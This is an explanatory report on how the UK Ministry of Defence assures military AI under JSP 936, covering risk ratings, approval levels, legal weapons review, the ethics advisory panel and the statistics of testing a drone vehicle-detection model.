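# Assurance of AI in UK defence: testing, human control and the limits on sharing lessons with civilian sectors

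## What defence AI assurance is and who carries it out in Britain

AI assurance means gathering and judging evidence that an artificial intelligence system does what it should, and telling the people who must rely on the system how much that evidence shows. The main policy on AI assurance in British defence is *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), or JSP 936, published by the Ministry of Defence (MOD). A Joint Service Publication (JSP) sets policy for the MOD's civilian and military staff.

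An analyst using software that marks vehicles in surveillance drone video looks mainly at the frames it flags, rather than watching all the footage. A commander then decides where to send a patrol, or where to fire, partly on the result. Before relying on the software, the commander would want to know how many vehicles it misses, how often it marks a barn or a tractor by mistake, and whether those figures hold in snow, at dusk, or with a different camera from the one that supplied the training footage. The commander would also want to know whether an enemy could hide a tank from it with netting or paint, how anyone would notice if its performance slipped, and who answers for a mistake. Commanders cannot work this out in the field, so someone else has to do it beforehand and give them the answers in a form they can use quickly.

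### The basic terms

The Ministry of Defence (MOD) deliberately defines AI loosely. In JSP 936, it uses the definition from the UK's 2021 National AI Strategy, which describes AI as "machines that perform tasks normally requiring human intelligence", especially machines that learn from data how to do those tasks. The MOD calls its chart of typical techniques "deliberately vague and incomplete" because the field moves too fast for a full list. The chart ranges from linear regression, a statistical method that predates computers, to large language models.

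The MOD defines an autonomous system as one that takes a high-level goal from a human operator, perceives its surroundings and chooses among several courses of action without depending on human oversight, although people may still oversee it. Its overall activity may be predictable even if its individual actions are not. An automated system performs only actions programmed in advance. A drone that flies a fixed route is therefore automated, while one that receives an area to search and picks its own route is autonomous. A drone that a pilot steers by radio is uncrewed but not autonomous. The vehicle-spotting software is not autonomous if it only marks images for an analyst, but it is AI, and JSP 936 covers it.

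Dependability is how far users can rely on a system to work safely, securely and correctly in a given context. The context includes the task, the people involved, the environment and the system's limits. The MOD sets no scale for dependability, but it requires that confidence in a system match the reliance people place on it. A tool that sorts old footage for later study therefore needs less evidence than the same tool used to inform a decision to strike.

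The operational design domain is the set of conditions for which engineers designed a system and in which tests have shown that it works. For the drone software, it might be daylight, temperate farmland, one type of camera and a certain range of heights. Engineers may have intended the software to cope with snow without having any snowy footage to test it on. Under JSP 936, the approved domain includes only conditions in which the system has demonstrated acceptable performance. The MOD warns that even within this domain, nobody can guarantee that the system will make no errors.

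Verification means checking that a system meets its stated requirements, while validation means checking that it meets its users' real need. If software is required to find nine in ten vehicles longer than four metres, a trial on fresh footage can verify that it does. But if the commander needs to tell an army lorry from a bus full of villagers, the software can pass that trial and still be useless or dangerous, and validation should catch this.

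Testing supplies much of the evidence for assurance. An assurer also checks where the training data came from, whether the supplier was competent and whether users understand the system's weaknesses, then judges whether the evidence is enough for the intended use. Regulation differs from both testing and assurance because a regulator sets rules and can enforce them. JSP 936 is internal policy that MOD staff apply to MOD projects, and it binds suppliers mainly through their contracts. It uses "must" for compulsory steps and "should" for recommended practice.

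In JSP 936, which has no one-line definition of assurance, the Ministry of Defence (MOD) starts from the methods engineers already use for ordinary software and adds requirements where those methods do not work for AI. In ordinary software, an engineer can trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it, and back. With machine learning, this is often impossible at the most detailed level, because nobody wrote the rule the model uses to distinguish a tank from a barn. The MOD calls this difficulty "assurance risk", meaning risk in the assurance process itself. Teams must not adopt AI where that risk is too great.

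### What the policy covers

The MOD's examples of AI covered by JSP 936 include large language models in personnel software, logistics planners, tools that propose courses of action to a headquarters, object recognition in surveillance systems, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in autonomous systems. The policy also covers AI in weapons, and the MOD singles out AI in "kinetic effects", its term for physical force, for special attention.

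The policy excludes, for example, public search engines, predictive text on phones, and common office tools such as Microsoft's Copilot when their output carries little risk. Users remain responsible for checking the output. Whether the policy applies depends more on purpose and risk than on technique, and the MOD looks in particular at whether someone developed or bought the item for a specific defence need. The policy could therefore cover a language model when a staff officer plans supplies with it, but not when a clerk uses the same model to draft a canteen notice. The MOD concedes that it cannot draw the line precisely, so it leaves much to the project team's judgement.

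The MOD also does not keep a list of acceptable and unacceptable systems. It holds that compliance depends on how a system does its job, so choices made during a system's life could make almost any concept pass or fail. It accepts that some concepts might be impossible to deliver responsibly but thinks this unlikely.

An AI system is assessed against the law, its project's own requirements and five ethical principles. The MOD published the principles in 2022 in a policy statement, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, and JSP 936 repeats them word for word. Human-centricity requires teams to assess a system's good and bad effects on people, including civilians and the targets of military action, over its whole life. Responsibility requires that someone answer for the system's outcomes and that the means of human control be defined. Understanding requires the relevant people to understand the system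 and its outputs well enough for their role. Bias and harm mitigation requires those in charge to look for unintended harms and reduce them, including harms that appear after the system learns or moves to a new use. Reliability requires the system to be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure.

A trial of the drone software can measure much of what the fifth principle covers. It can also show whether the software mistakes one region's civilian pick-ups for military vehicles, which is relevant to the fourth. The other principles depend far more on judgement, and the MOD expects teams almost always to have to balance one principle against another.

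### From the 2022 strategy to the 2026 investment plan

The principles appeared alongside the Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022), which committed every part of defence to adopting AI "at pace and scale". The strategy highlighted a trial in May 2021, during Exercise Spring Storm, in which soldiers of the 20th Armoured Infantry Brigade used a machine learning tool that processed data on terrain and surroundings. The ministry reported that the tool cut planning time significantly and matched or bettered the human team's results. It gave no figures for either claim, though a commander would need them to decide whether to trust the tool.

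JSP 936 followed in November 2024 and turned the principles into duties. Its cover note describes the policy as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development. It asks teams that cannot yet comply to understand the risk and plan how they will. The presence of a requirement in JSP 936 therefore does not show that projects meet it. The MOD also undertook to review the policy at least every two years, with the first review due by November 2026.

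Two months later, on 10 January 2025, the House of Commons Defence Committee published *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* (2025). The MPs found a "say-do gap" between official statements, which presented AI as a transformation of warfare, and the department's actions, which treated it as a novelty. The 2022 strategy had set few dated targets, and the MOD had missed one of them, which was to have cloud computing for material classified Secret by the end of 2022. Two and a half years after the strategy had asked the parts of defence for AI plans, only the Army had published a full AI strategy. The committee concluded that responsibility for AI was diffuse and wanted the Chief of the Defence Staff, the head of the armed forces, to lead the transformation.

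Several of the committee's witnesses came from companies with a commercial interest in faster procurement, including Palantir, Anduril and Faculty. The hearings were held in February and March 2024, before JSP 936 was published, and the MPs reserved judgement on the new policy. They also left safety and accountability aside because a House of Lords committee had covered AI in weapons in December 2023. The report is good evidence that adoption is slow and responsibility is scattered, but it offers little on whether the systems in use are sound.

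The Strategic Defence Review of 2025, a ten-year blueprint for the armed forces, pushed the services further towards AI. According to the House of Lords Library, the Army, the Royal Navy and the RAF are all expected to operate a mix of crewed and uncrewed equipment under the review. On 30 June 2026, *£15 billion new funding boost to transform Armed Forces* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) announced funding and the plan that implements the review. In that plan, *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026), the Ministry of Defence promised a new strategic approach to AI, "clear policy frameworks" for dependable AI and its responsible use, and a first version of a defence-wide Secret cloud later in 2026.

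A change of prime minister has not slowed this down. On 24 August 2026 Andy Burnham signed an agreement that lets the UK train military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data, and on 22 September he announced a partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy. Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, see an opportunity for responsible leadership, but warn that rapid investment may undermine security unless the government adds guardrails such as mandatory testing and openness about how it implements AI. On paper, MOD teams already have to test, since JSP 936 requires them to demonstrate performance across the operational design domain. It is harder to establish who checks that they have done so and how much of the results anyone outside the MOD sees.

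### Who does what

Several bodies share the work:

- The Defence AI and Autonomy Unit (DAU), which the MOD set up in 2018, writes the policy on AI and its ethics.
- The Defence AI Centre (DAIC), which the government announced in 2020, gives technical guidance and manages JSP 936 jointly with the DAU.
- The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) carries out research and keeps scientific skills in-house, so that the MOD can judge what suppliers offer it.
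- The front-line commands, such as the Army and the Royal Navy, put systems into use and have AI centres of their own.
- The Defence Safety Authority regulates safety across defence, independently of the people who buy and operate the equipment, and investigates accidents.

Each major MOD organisation has a Responsible AI Senior Officer who answers for its use of AI. The relationship between these bodies has never been entirely clear. The trade association techUK told the House of Commons Defence Committee that it did not know whether the DAIC could impose an approach on the services, and other witnesses were unsure whether the centre had any premises. Its head was a one-star officer (a brigadier or equivalent), and the MPs took this as a sign of limited influence.

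The defence reforms of 2025 and 2026 have since reorganised seventeen organisations into four "Areas", under the MOD's top civil servant, the Chief of the Defence Staff, the Chief of Defence Nuclear and a new National Armaments Director, who is responsible for buying and supporting equipment. Dstl keeps its name but now comes under a Director General Innovation in the armaments director's group. The Director General also runs UK Defence Innovation, an agency that the MOD launched in July 2025 to bring new technology into service quickly. The MOD wrote JSP 936 for the older structure and gave many of the duties in it to the heads of budget-holding organisations, so those duties now have to fit the four Areas.

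The DAIC also keeps its name. In 2022 the MOD described it as the focal point for research and technical issues, but in the 2026 plan the MOD wants to develop it as the "enduring centre for AI delivery". If it also continues to manage JSP 936, the same body will be pushing to get AI into service and helping to run the policy that can hold it back.

Responsibility for assurance is now clearer at the top but shared among more bodies, two of them new. Taskforce RAID (Rapid AI Delivery), which the government announced in June 2026, works in sprints of six to nine months and reports directly to the Chief of the Defence Staff. That reporting line partly meets the MPs' call for senior leadership. The Uncrewed Systems Centre in Swindon is to set common standards and "assurance models" for uncrewed systems, and has taken a lead role in working out how to regulate autonomy.

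### The scale of British defence AI

There is little public data on the size of the sector. The engineering firms KBR and Frazer-Nash Consultancy told the House of Commons Defence Committee that UK military AI was worth about £285 million in 2023 and would reach £1.2 billion by 2028. Research for the government in 2023 counted 3,713 AI companies in the country, but nobody knows how many of them work on defence.

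In the 2026 plan, the Ministry of Defence sets aside over £5 billion for autonomous systems in the four years to 2029–30, out of a total defence budget of £298 billion. A year earlier, the UK government's *Major £5 billion technology investment accelerates UK defence innovation* had put the figure at more than £4 billion. The two figures may not cover exactly the same period, so the difference is only a rough measure of growth.

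Ministers and officials have described the £5 billion as going to "autonomous systems", "advanced uncrewed systems" and a "drone transformation". Under the definitions in JSP 936, a drone under a pilot's remote control is not autonomous, so the £5 billion is not a figure for AI. A separate breakdown of spending on new technology comes closer to one. Its line for AI and autonomy rises from £380 million in 2026–27 to £1.3 billion in 2029–30, a total of about £3.6 billion over the four years, while its line for uncrewed systems falls from £330 million to £160 million. The MOD describes the plan's figures as indicative and may still defer or cancel programmes.

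Projects devoted to AI alone are much smaller. Taskforce RAID has £100 million over the four years. Another £100 million is for Project FRONTIER and related work. FRONTIER supplies decision-support software. A further £80 million goes to AI that helps Army commanders make decisions. Most of the AI will arrive as part of larger programmes. One is the £1.8 billion Digital Targeting Web, a network to link sensors, decision-makers and weapons. Another is Project NYX, which is to deliver up to 24 armed autonomous drones by 2030. In the back office, at least 20,000 people already have AI tools in the MOD's enterprise software.

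## How a defence AI project is rated for risk and approved

An Army team that wants to use the vehicle-spotting software to sort old surveillance footage must carry out an ethical risk assessment at the outset. The result determines how senior the person approving the project must be. The assessment covers all five of the MOD's principles, including reliability, so a tendency to lose vehicles in fog counts as an ethical risk as well as an engineering fault.

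### The assessment and the approval levels

Under the principle of human-centricity, the Ministry of Defence requires the team to list everyone the drone software could affect, from the analysts to the people in the footage. The team assesses the effect on each group and repeats this for every mode or level of autonomy the system has. The MOD treats harm as distinct from a weapon's intended effect, so a missile does not fail the assessment for destroying its target. The team should still be able to show that the benefit of using AI outweighs any wider damage, for example to a population's health or food supply.

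The team must also take legal advice at the start. If it rates an AI component as major or higher, it should record why it chose AI over an existing technology, and someone at the appropriate level should agree.

Each use of a system then needs its own rating, which combines how bad a harm would be with how likely it is. The five possible ratings lead to three levels of approval:

| Rating | Who approves |
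|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The Second Permanent Secretary, or ministers by exception |
| Major | A defence-wide body, such as the Joint Requirements Oversight Committee or the Investment Approvals Committee |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation that runs the project, such as the Army, which may delegate the decision to its ordinary business processes |

The Second Permanent Secretary is the MOD's second most senior civil servant. The two committees consider what equipment the forces need and whether to pay for it. Projects normally reach them because they are expensive or could seriously disrupt defence, but an AI project can reach them, or a minister, on ethical risk alone. This matters because a small team can adapt an existing model for a dangerous use at very little cost.

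The MOD has published the approval levels but not the scoring criteria, which belong to the unpublished Part 2 of JSP 936. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what makes a project severe. Under the published part, project leaders must tell their Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO) about any project of "medium or high risk", but neither term appears on the five-step scale.

### One model, two uses

The ratings and figures in this example are invented. The Army team first uses the model to search footage several years old, so that trainers can find clips of vehicles. The model labels some tractors as military lorries, and a trainer who opens the wrong clip loses a minute. Errors are common but do little harm, so the team rates the risk of this use as minor, and a manager within the Army approves it.

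A year later, a headquarters connects the same model, with its code unchanged, to live video and uses it to suggest targets. Suppose 1,000 civilian vehicles pass under the drones each week and the model marks 2 per cent of them as military. Each of those 20 errors would have wasted a minute in the archive, but now puts a civilian vehicle on a list of possible targets.

As a safeguard, the headquarters proposes that an analyst compare every suggestion with a second source. The team expects the analyst to reject 19 of the 20 false suggestions each week, so one would reach the commander. On that assumption, the team rates the risk of the new use as major, and the decision moves from the Army to a defence-wide committee. But if time pressure causes analysts to reject only half of the false suggestions, ten a week reach the commander. The risk is then severe, and the decision should have gone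 to the Second Permanent Secretary.

| Use of the model | False suggestions that survive the check each week | Rating in the example | Approval level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting archive footage | 20, with no check | Minor | The Army, at a delegated level |
| Suggesting targets, if analysts reject 19 in 20 errors | 1 | Major | A defence-wide committee |
| Suggesting targets, if analysts reject half the errors | 10 | Severe | The Second Permanent Secretary, or exceptionally a minister |

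A project can be sent to the wrong level for approval because the level depends on residual risk, which the Ministry of Defence (MOD) defines as the severity of a risk if the safeguards are in place and "working as intended". There is a good reason to use residual risk. If the MOD used inherent risk (the risk before any safeguards), nearly every project connected with weapons would go to the top level, and a team would gain nothing in the approval process by making its system safer. But the definition assumes that the safeguards work, so a team can easily lower its project's rating by adding a human check to the plan, before anyone has tested the check.

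In December 2025, Alex Blanchard of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute told the Ministry of Defence's ethics advisers that a false output from decision-support software causes harm only if a person accepts it and acts on it (*AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes*, 2025). Efforts to reduce the risk must therefore focus on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard the software's output. Users may not do this reliably. Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* cites officials who told Bloomberg that some American staff relied too much on the AI in their targeting system before a strike that hit an Iranian school in February 2026.

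JSP 936 gives an approver grounds to question the team closely, because it requires teams to analyse how they divide tasks between people and machines and to involve users in testing. An approver could ask how many planted errors analysts caught in a realistic trial, or what the rating would be if they caught only half. However, the paragraphs on rating do not require the approver to ask either question, and there may have been no trial when a project starts.

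The team must repeat the assessment when a material change to the project alters its risks. When the context of use changes, it must also re-examine how people exercise control. In a real headquarters, the move from archive to targeting could be gradual and so less obvious than in the example. The model might first run on live video for general awareness, then have its labels added to a shared map, and some months later a planner might start drawing up target lists from that map. At the December meeting, members of the ethics panel warned that AI used well before a targeting decision can have an "invisible" but significant influence on it. They suggested that future doctrine cover how to trace where AI has informed many smaller actions.

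Tracing is difficult even in office work. Thomas (2026) reported in November, in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, that a freedom of information request showed the MOD does not centrally track AI use in its policy documents and leaves individual staff to verify what AI generates. JSP 936 requires any document produced with the help of AI to state this clearly. If staff comply, readers can tell whether AI contributed to a particular document, but the department still has no overall count.

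### Weapons, contentious uses and the duty to stop

The MOD gives special attention to AI in "kinetic effects" and to novel or contentious uses. The team must refer either kind of project to the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit, and notify the Defence AI Centre, "where the level of ethical risk warrants top-level departmental ownership". It is unclear whether that condition applies to these special cases or only to other projects. If it does apply to them, a team that rates a weapons project as moderate risk need not refer it, and if that rating is too low, the central unit may never find out.

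It is also uncertain whether software that suggests targets falls under kinetic effects when a person makes the decision and another system fires. The MOD's guidance on software that gives advice is more useful here. Teams should identify what other sources of information the operator has and how much the AI influences the operator's decision. An analyst with a second camera and ten minutes is better able to check the model's label than one with only the label and a few seconds.

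A project may have to stop even after it is approved. If significant harm is imminent, severe harm is already happening or there is a risk of catastrophe, the MOD requires people to halt development or deployment "in a safe manner" until they can manage the risk. They must also withdraw any system in operation that behaves outside acceptable bounds until it has been reviewed at the appropriate level. Halting safely matters in war because troops who suddenly lose a system that warns them of incoming drones may be worse off than troops with a faulty one. However, someone first has to notice the fault, and the MOD's paragraph on halting does not specify who gives the order.

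### Legal review of new weapons

A new weapon also needs a legal review, separate from the risk rating. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims that the UK ratified in 1998, requires this review. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

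Reviewers first check whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, as treaties ban chemical weapons. They then ask whether it would by its nature cause unnecessary suffering, whether it would do widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment, and whether forces can direct it at a specific military target. The last question causes most of the difficulty with AI. The review considers the weapon's normal or expected use. It does not approve individual attacks, so a commander with a lawful weapon must still decide before each one whether the target is military and whether the likely harm to civilians is excessive.

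In the UK, military lawyers at the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre, the MOD's think tank in Shrivenham, have carried out these reviews. The MOD published a description of the procedure in 2016, including the questions the lawyers ask. It does not publish the reviews themselves, and the treaty does not require it to, so outsiders cannot learn what the lawyers concluded about a given system or what test results they saw.

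The drone software plainly does not need a review when it is used in the archive. Once it suggests targets, a lawyer could regard it as part of a means or method of warfare, which would require a review, or as an intelligence tool that merely informs people who use weapons, which would not. The treaty does not define these terms closely enough to settle the question.

If the software does need a review, one review is unlikely to be enough. Reviewers have long dealt with automation in systems such as the UK's Phalanx, which the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) describes among automatic air defence systems that respond to incoming threats faster than a human operator can. Engineers programmed its responses, so a lawyer can examine them and expect the same ones next year. A machine learning model, however, changes whenever engineers retrain it. Retraining on new footage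 might help the drone software find more tanks but also make it more likely to mistake a bus for a troop carrier. The evidence that the software can tell soldiers from civilians would then be out of date, even though the camera, the aircraft and the user manual had stayed the same.

If the lawyers reviewed every update, teams that retrain a model weekly to keep up with an enemy's camouflage would soon outpace them. The lawyers could instead approve the model within limits, such as certain types of target, certain terrain and a maximum error rate on civilian vehicles, and review it again if an update went beyond those limits. That only works if someone tests each version against the limits before release. A model that keeps learning in the field has no finished version to test, so the engineers would have to restrict what it can learn or freeze it at intervals.

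### Tailoring

The Ministry of Defence allows projects that cannot meet every requirement in JSP 936 to depart from it through "tailoring". The team must assess the additional risk that a departure creates and manage it along with the project's other risks. Older AI systems that are still running, or that someone wants to use for a new purpose, should comply as far as possible, and the team must tailor any requirements they cannot meet.

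JSP 936 requires teams to record where data came from and how it reached the AI. The supplier of a large language model may be unable to provide this record for text gathered from across the internet. The team could note the gap, test the model more heavily for the faults that bad data might cause, and limit its use to tasks where those faults would do little harm. If teams could not tailor the requirement in this way, the MOD would have to give up many useful products, or teams would quietly ignore the rule.

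The team that wants an exemption also estimates how much risk it adds, so it could understate that risk. The two paragraphs on tailoring do not list any requirements that teams must always meet, or name anyone who must approve the exemption itself. If the extra risk is large enough, it should raise the project's rating and send it to a more senior approver, but that also depends on the team estimating the risk honestly.

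### The senior officers and their first report

The RAISO in each major organisation must ensure that its AI projects are suitably assured. When a system passes from developers to users in another organisation, the RAISO there must understand and accept the risk of using it. As recommended practice, large or ethically risky projects should also have an ethics manager, who may hold another job too, and some form of independent ethics assurance.

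Every year, the executive board of each organisation must give the Second Permanent Secretary a statement of AI ethical assurance, backed by evidence that an auditor could examine. The Ministry of Defence summarised the first set in October 2025. Its *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) lists seventeen organisations with a RAISO, including the Army, the Atomic Weapons Establishment and the Oil and Pipeline Agency. It describes the RAISOs' role as "strategic and facilitative", and states that they do not test or certify systems or take responsibility for assuring individual ones. Project teams and technical experts do that work, and most risks stay at local level unless a project's senior owner passes them up.

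The MOD judged its responsible use of AI to be at a "formative stage". Several organisations had built the requirements of JSP 936 into their existing checks, while a minority said they were not yet using AI. Over half had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. Organisations also wanted more consistent contract terms with suppliers. The biggest problem in every statement was a shortage of suitably qualified and experienced people. This shortage matters for the approval levels because a committee can do little with a risk assessment if neither its members nor its advisers can judge its quality.

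The MOD nevertheless concluded that "the level of governance matches the level of AI activity". The evidence for this is thin. Organisations reported on themselves, and the summary does not mention whether anyone audited the evidence behind their reports. It also does not give the number of AI projects at each risk rating, of projects that senior officials refused or halted, or of requirements that teams dropped through tailoring. It shows that the organisations have appointed people and begun to write procedures, but not whether a dangerous project would reach the officials who should review it. The summary ends by promising to act on "the report's recommendations", but the public version does not list any. The MOD appears not to have published a successor for 2026 by early December.

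### The AI Ethics Advisory Panel

The AI Ethics Advisory Panel has been the main source of outside challenge to the MOD's AI policy. Its terms of reference, the Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Expert Advisory Panel TORs* (2020), required it to provide "expert advice, scrutiny and challenge", and it began work in 2021. It helped to draft the five ethical principles and later commented on draft policy and real projects. The Ministry of Defence states on the panel's web page that the panel has no power to make decisions and is not a formal part of the department's governance, so projects do not need its approval.

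At the December 2025 meeting, the panel's members included academics, an engineer from the arms manufacturer BAE Systems, and Richard Moyes of Article 36, a campaign group named after the treaty provision. The panel was set up to challenge the department about AI, but for most of its life its chair was the Second Permanent Secretary, who also approves severe and critical projects and receives the annual statements. Paul Lincoln held both posts in January 2024, according to a membership list from the Ministry of Defence (2024). He had also told a House of Lords committee, in evidence published by UK Parliament, that he had overall responsibility to ministers for implementing the defence AI strategy.

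The Ministry of Defence (MOD) was slow to make the work of its AI Ethics Advisory Panel public. Drone Wars UK's *Military AI* (2023) reported that independent members had repeatedly urged the panel to work openly, while the MOD refused to publish its minutes. The campaign group obtained papers through a freedom of information request and published them. The policy had changed by the panel's tenth meeting, and the MOD's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 19 February 2025* (2025) record a commitment to publish minutes routinely. They also note that some Responsible AI Senior Officers (RAISOs) attended as observers to learn more about AI.

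The panel's eleventh meeting, on 3 December 2025, came almost ten months after the previous one and lasted an hour and a half. The MOD's Chief Scientific Adviser stood in as chair, as officials had not yet confirmed a permanent chair following the defence reforms. Members asked to meet more often so that they could help shape policy, and the MOD promised to draw up a plan for regular meetings. This appears to be the last meeting on the public record. In autumn 2026, Drone Wars UK reported that the MOD had replaced the panel with an AI Expert Advisory Group, and remarked that the ministry apparently preferred experts to ethics. The new name is weak evidence of that, because the old panel was also made up largely of experts. It matters more whether the new group includes critics and meets regularly, and whether the MOD publishes its minutes.

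### Whether the MOD should judge itself

Every approval level in JSP 936 lies within the MOD or with its ministers, so critics say the department is assessing its own work. Mariarosaria Taddeo, an Oxford academic who sat on the ethics panel and received research funding from the MOD's laboratory, gave the Lords committee a milder form of this warning in 2023. She said the government's proposal to leave AI regulation largely to existing bodies "might lead us to too little regulation" in defence, according to Drone Wars UK's *MoD’s AI ethics panel expert tells Lord’s Committee* (2023).

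There is a serious case for keeping the decision within defence. Commanders and ministers answer for the use of force, and they cannot fully do so if an outside body decides which systems they may have. They also have to weigh the danger of not having a system. An imperfect detector may mark a bus as a tank, but a tired analyst working without one may do the same, or may miss a tank that then kills a patrol. Ministers answer to Parliament for both kinds of harm, whereas an outside regulator might be blamed only for the errors of systems it approved, which would tempt it to refuse too many.

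However, Parliament can only question what it knows about. In February 2026 the defence minister Luke Pollard declined to set out the scope of one AI project. He said in a written answer that the MOD does not routinely give detailed commentary on the development, deployment or performance of AI projects, because this could harm national security (Parallel Parliament, *Electronic Warfare*, 2026). That may be justified in a particular case, but as a general practice it leaves MPs with little to examine.

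Pressure to adopt AI has also grown. In a June 2026 letter, included in the Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), the Defence Secretary and senior leaders told staff that it was important to adopt AI faster than the country's adversaries. Taskforce RAID, the new unit for rapid delivery, has ministerial "exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls", according to Drone Wars UK. These exemptions may not extend to JSP 936. But under JSP 936, the Investment Approvals Committee is one of the approval routes for projects rated major, so if the taskforce's projects bypass the committee, the MOD would need to explain who approves them.

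The two sides are partly arguing about different things. A commander or minister can keep the final decision while someone with no stake in the project checks the risk assessment, repeats a sample of the tests and tells the decision-maker what is wrong. The Defence Safety Authority already provides some independence of this kind on safety. For advice on ethics, the Government Digital Service (GDS) has a Responsible AI Advisory Panel that would be easy to copy. It has an independent chair and 14 external members, and first met in March 2026. Ministers and senior officials attend. The panel only advises, as the MOD's did, but its chair does not also have to approve the projects.

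## How a model is tested before and after it enters service

An official who approves the vehicle-spotting software for live use relies on test results from the project team. JSP 936 sets out the work behind those results, from the first list of possible failures to checks on a model that has been in service for years. The Ministry of Defence requires each team to define performance targets for the conditions of use, as JSP 936 does not set a pass mark. The team must then show that the model meets those targets, with more confidence where a failure would do more harm.

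### Hazards and requirements

Testing starts with a hazard analysis, in which the team lists the dangers that AI adds to the system, including ways its data could fail. For the drone software, the list might include a lens that ices over, a new enemy lorry missing from the training images, and footage in which annotators labelled ambulances as troop carriers. The team passes each new hazard to the engineers responsible for the safety of the whole system, who add a requirement to deal with it. The fix may lie outside the model, since a heated lens may be cheaper than training a model to cope with ice. The Ministry of Defence also requires teams to consider failures that spread between connected systems. For example, a tank wrongly marked on a shared map could cause a route planner to send a convoy down a more dangerous road.

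Engineers working by themselves miss some hazards. Kainos, a software company that worked with Dstl on applying the MOD's ethical principles, describes workshops on ethics and harm at the Defence AI Centre. Teams considered what might happen if someone used a system outside its intended context, misused it by accident or abused it. The company reports that the results typically informed the system's testing strategy.

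Engineers cannot test a learned model's detailed rules one by one because nobody writes them. The Ministry of Defence requires the team to show that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet the intent of the broader requirement for what the software must do. The data therefore serves as much of the specification. If the software must detect lorries on temperate farmland, the team has to state what mix of seasons, crops, heights and vehicle types the images should contain, and what the team will do where footage is scarce.

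Where AI replaces an older method, the MOD allows a team to aim for performance that is "Globally At Least Equivalent". If analysts watching footage miss 12 per cent of vehicles, software that misses 10 per cent could meet this target. But software that meets the target overall can still have a serious weakness. Tired analysts miss vehicles more or less at random, whereas the software might miss every vehicle under a certain kind of netting, and an enemy can exploit a consistent failure far more easily.

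### Data for training and data for checking

The Ministry of Defence asks teams to show that their data is relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. Relevant data suits the intended use, so footage of desert convoys is little help to a model meant for Estonian farmland. Complete data covers the full range of inputs and accounts for how often each occurs in reality. Balanced data contains enough examples of rare things for the model to learn them, so a team might include far more ambulances than a drone would normally film. Accurate data comes from sensors like those on the operational system and has labels on the right objects.

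Testing a model on balanced data, with equal numbers of military and civilian vehicles, can make its alerts look more reliable than they will be in service. Suppose a model detects 95 per cent of military vehicles and wrongly marks 2 per cent of civilian ones as military. In a test with 1,000 of each, it marks 950 military vehicles and 20 civilian ones, so about 98 per cent of its alerts are right. On a road where only 10 vehicles in 1,000 are military, the same model produces about 10 correct alerts and 20 false ones, so only a third are right. A commander who has seen only the first result will trust the alerts far too much. The team therefore needs to report results for a realistic mix of traffic as well.

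The MOD requires separate training, test and verification data. The model learns from the training data. Developers use the test data to judge when it has learned enough, and a separate team uses the verification data to check the result. Many engineers outside defence use "validation data" for what the MOD calls test data, and "test data" for what it calls verification data. An MOD reader may therefore misinterpret a supplier's test score.

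The separation matters because developers who try 50 versions of a model and keep the one that scores best on the test data have partly fitted the model to that data. Video needs extra care because two frames from the same second are almost the same picture. If a developer shuffles the frames of one flight and splits them among the three sets, the verification data will contain near copies of the training images, and the model will seem much better than it is. The Ministry of Defence recommends collecting verification data separately where possible, which for the drone software would mean different flights, on different days and over different ground.

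Teams must also keep their data under version control. If an engineer later finds that one camera was faulty, the team can use the version history and the records of where the data came from to identify which models were trained on its footage.

### How many failure-free trials support a claim

Nobody can test the drone software on every possible image. A US Department of Defense (2025) guidebook for government test teams explains that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components because their outputs are unpredictable in practice, they can be sensitive to small changes in input, and some are complex and opaque. If ordinary software handles the inputs 10 and 20 correctly, a tester can often argue that it will also handle 15. That argument is weak for a model whose answer may change when a shadow moves. Testers therefore run the model on a sample of images and work out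 how far the results apply to images they have not tested.

Consider a grave error, such as marking a bus full of villagers as a troop carrier. Let *p* be the chance of this error each time a bus passes. If the trials are independent, the chance that one goes well is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* in a row go well is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The team wants to claim with 95 per cent confidence that *p* is below 1 per cent. It needs enough trials that a model with a 1 per cent error rate would get through them all without an error no more than 5 per cent of the time:

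0.99^*n* ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99, or about 298.1. The team therefore needs 299 buses and no errors. The same calculation for other error rates gives these figures:

| Claim, with 95 per cent confidence | Trials needed, with no errors |
|---|---|
| Error rate below 10 per cent | 29 |
| Error rate below 1 per cent | 299 |
| Error rate below 0.1 per cent | 2,995 |
| Error rate below 0.01 per cent | 29,956 |

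As a rule of thumb, the number of error-free trials needed to show with 95 per cent confidence that a model's error rate is below a given limit is three divided by that limit, so a limit ten times lower needs about ten times as many trials. If the limit is 1 per cent, a model with an error rate at or above it would fail the test at least 95 times in 100. This does not mean that a particular model that has passed has a 95 per cent chance of being good enough.

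Good models often fail such a test as well. A model with a true error rate of 0.5 per cent, half the limit, has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 299 trials without an error. If the team then finds a reason to discount the error, or repeats the test until the model passes, the result no longer provides 95 per cent confidence. The team could instead decide in advance to allow one error, which raises the number of trials to 473.

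Independent trials are also hard to obtain. At 25 frames a second, 299 frames make up about 12 seconds of video, possibly of the same bus on the same road. If the software labels the first frame correctly, it will probably label the rest correctly too, so the clip is closer to one trial than to 299.

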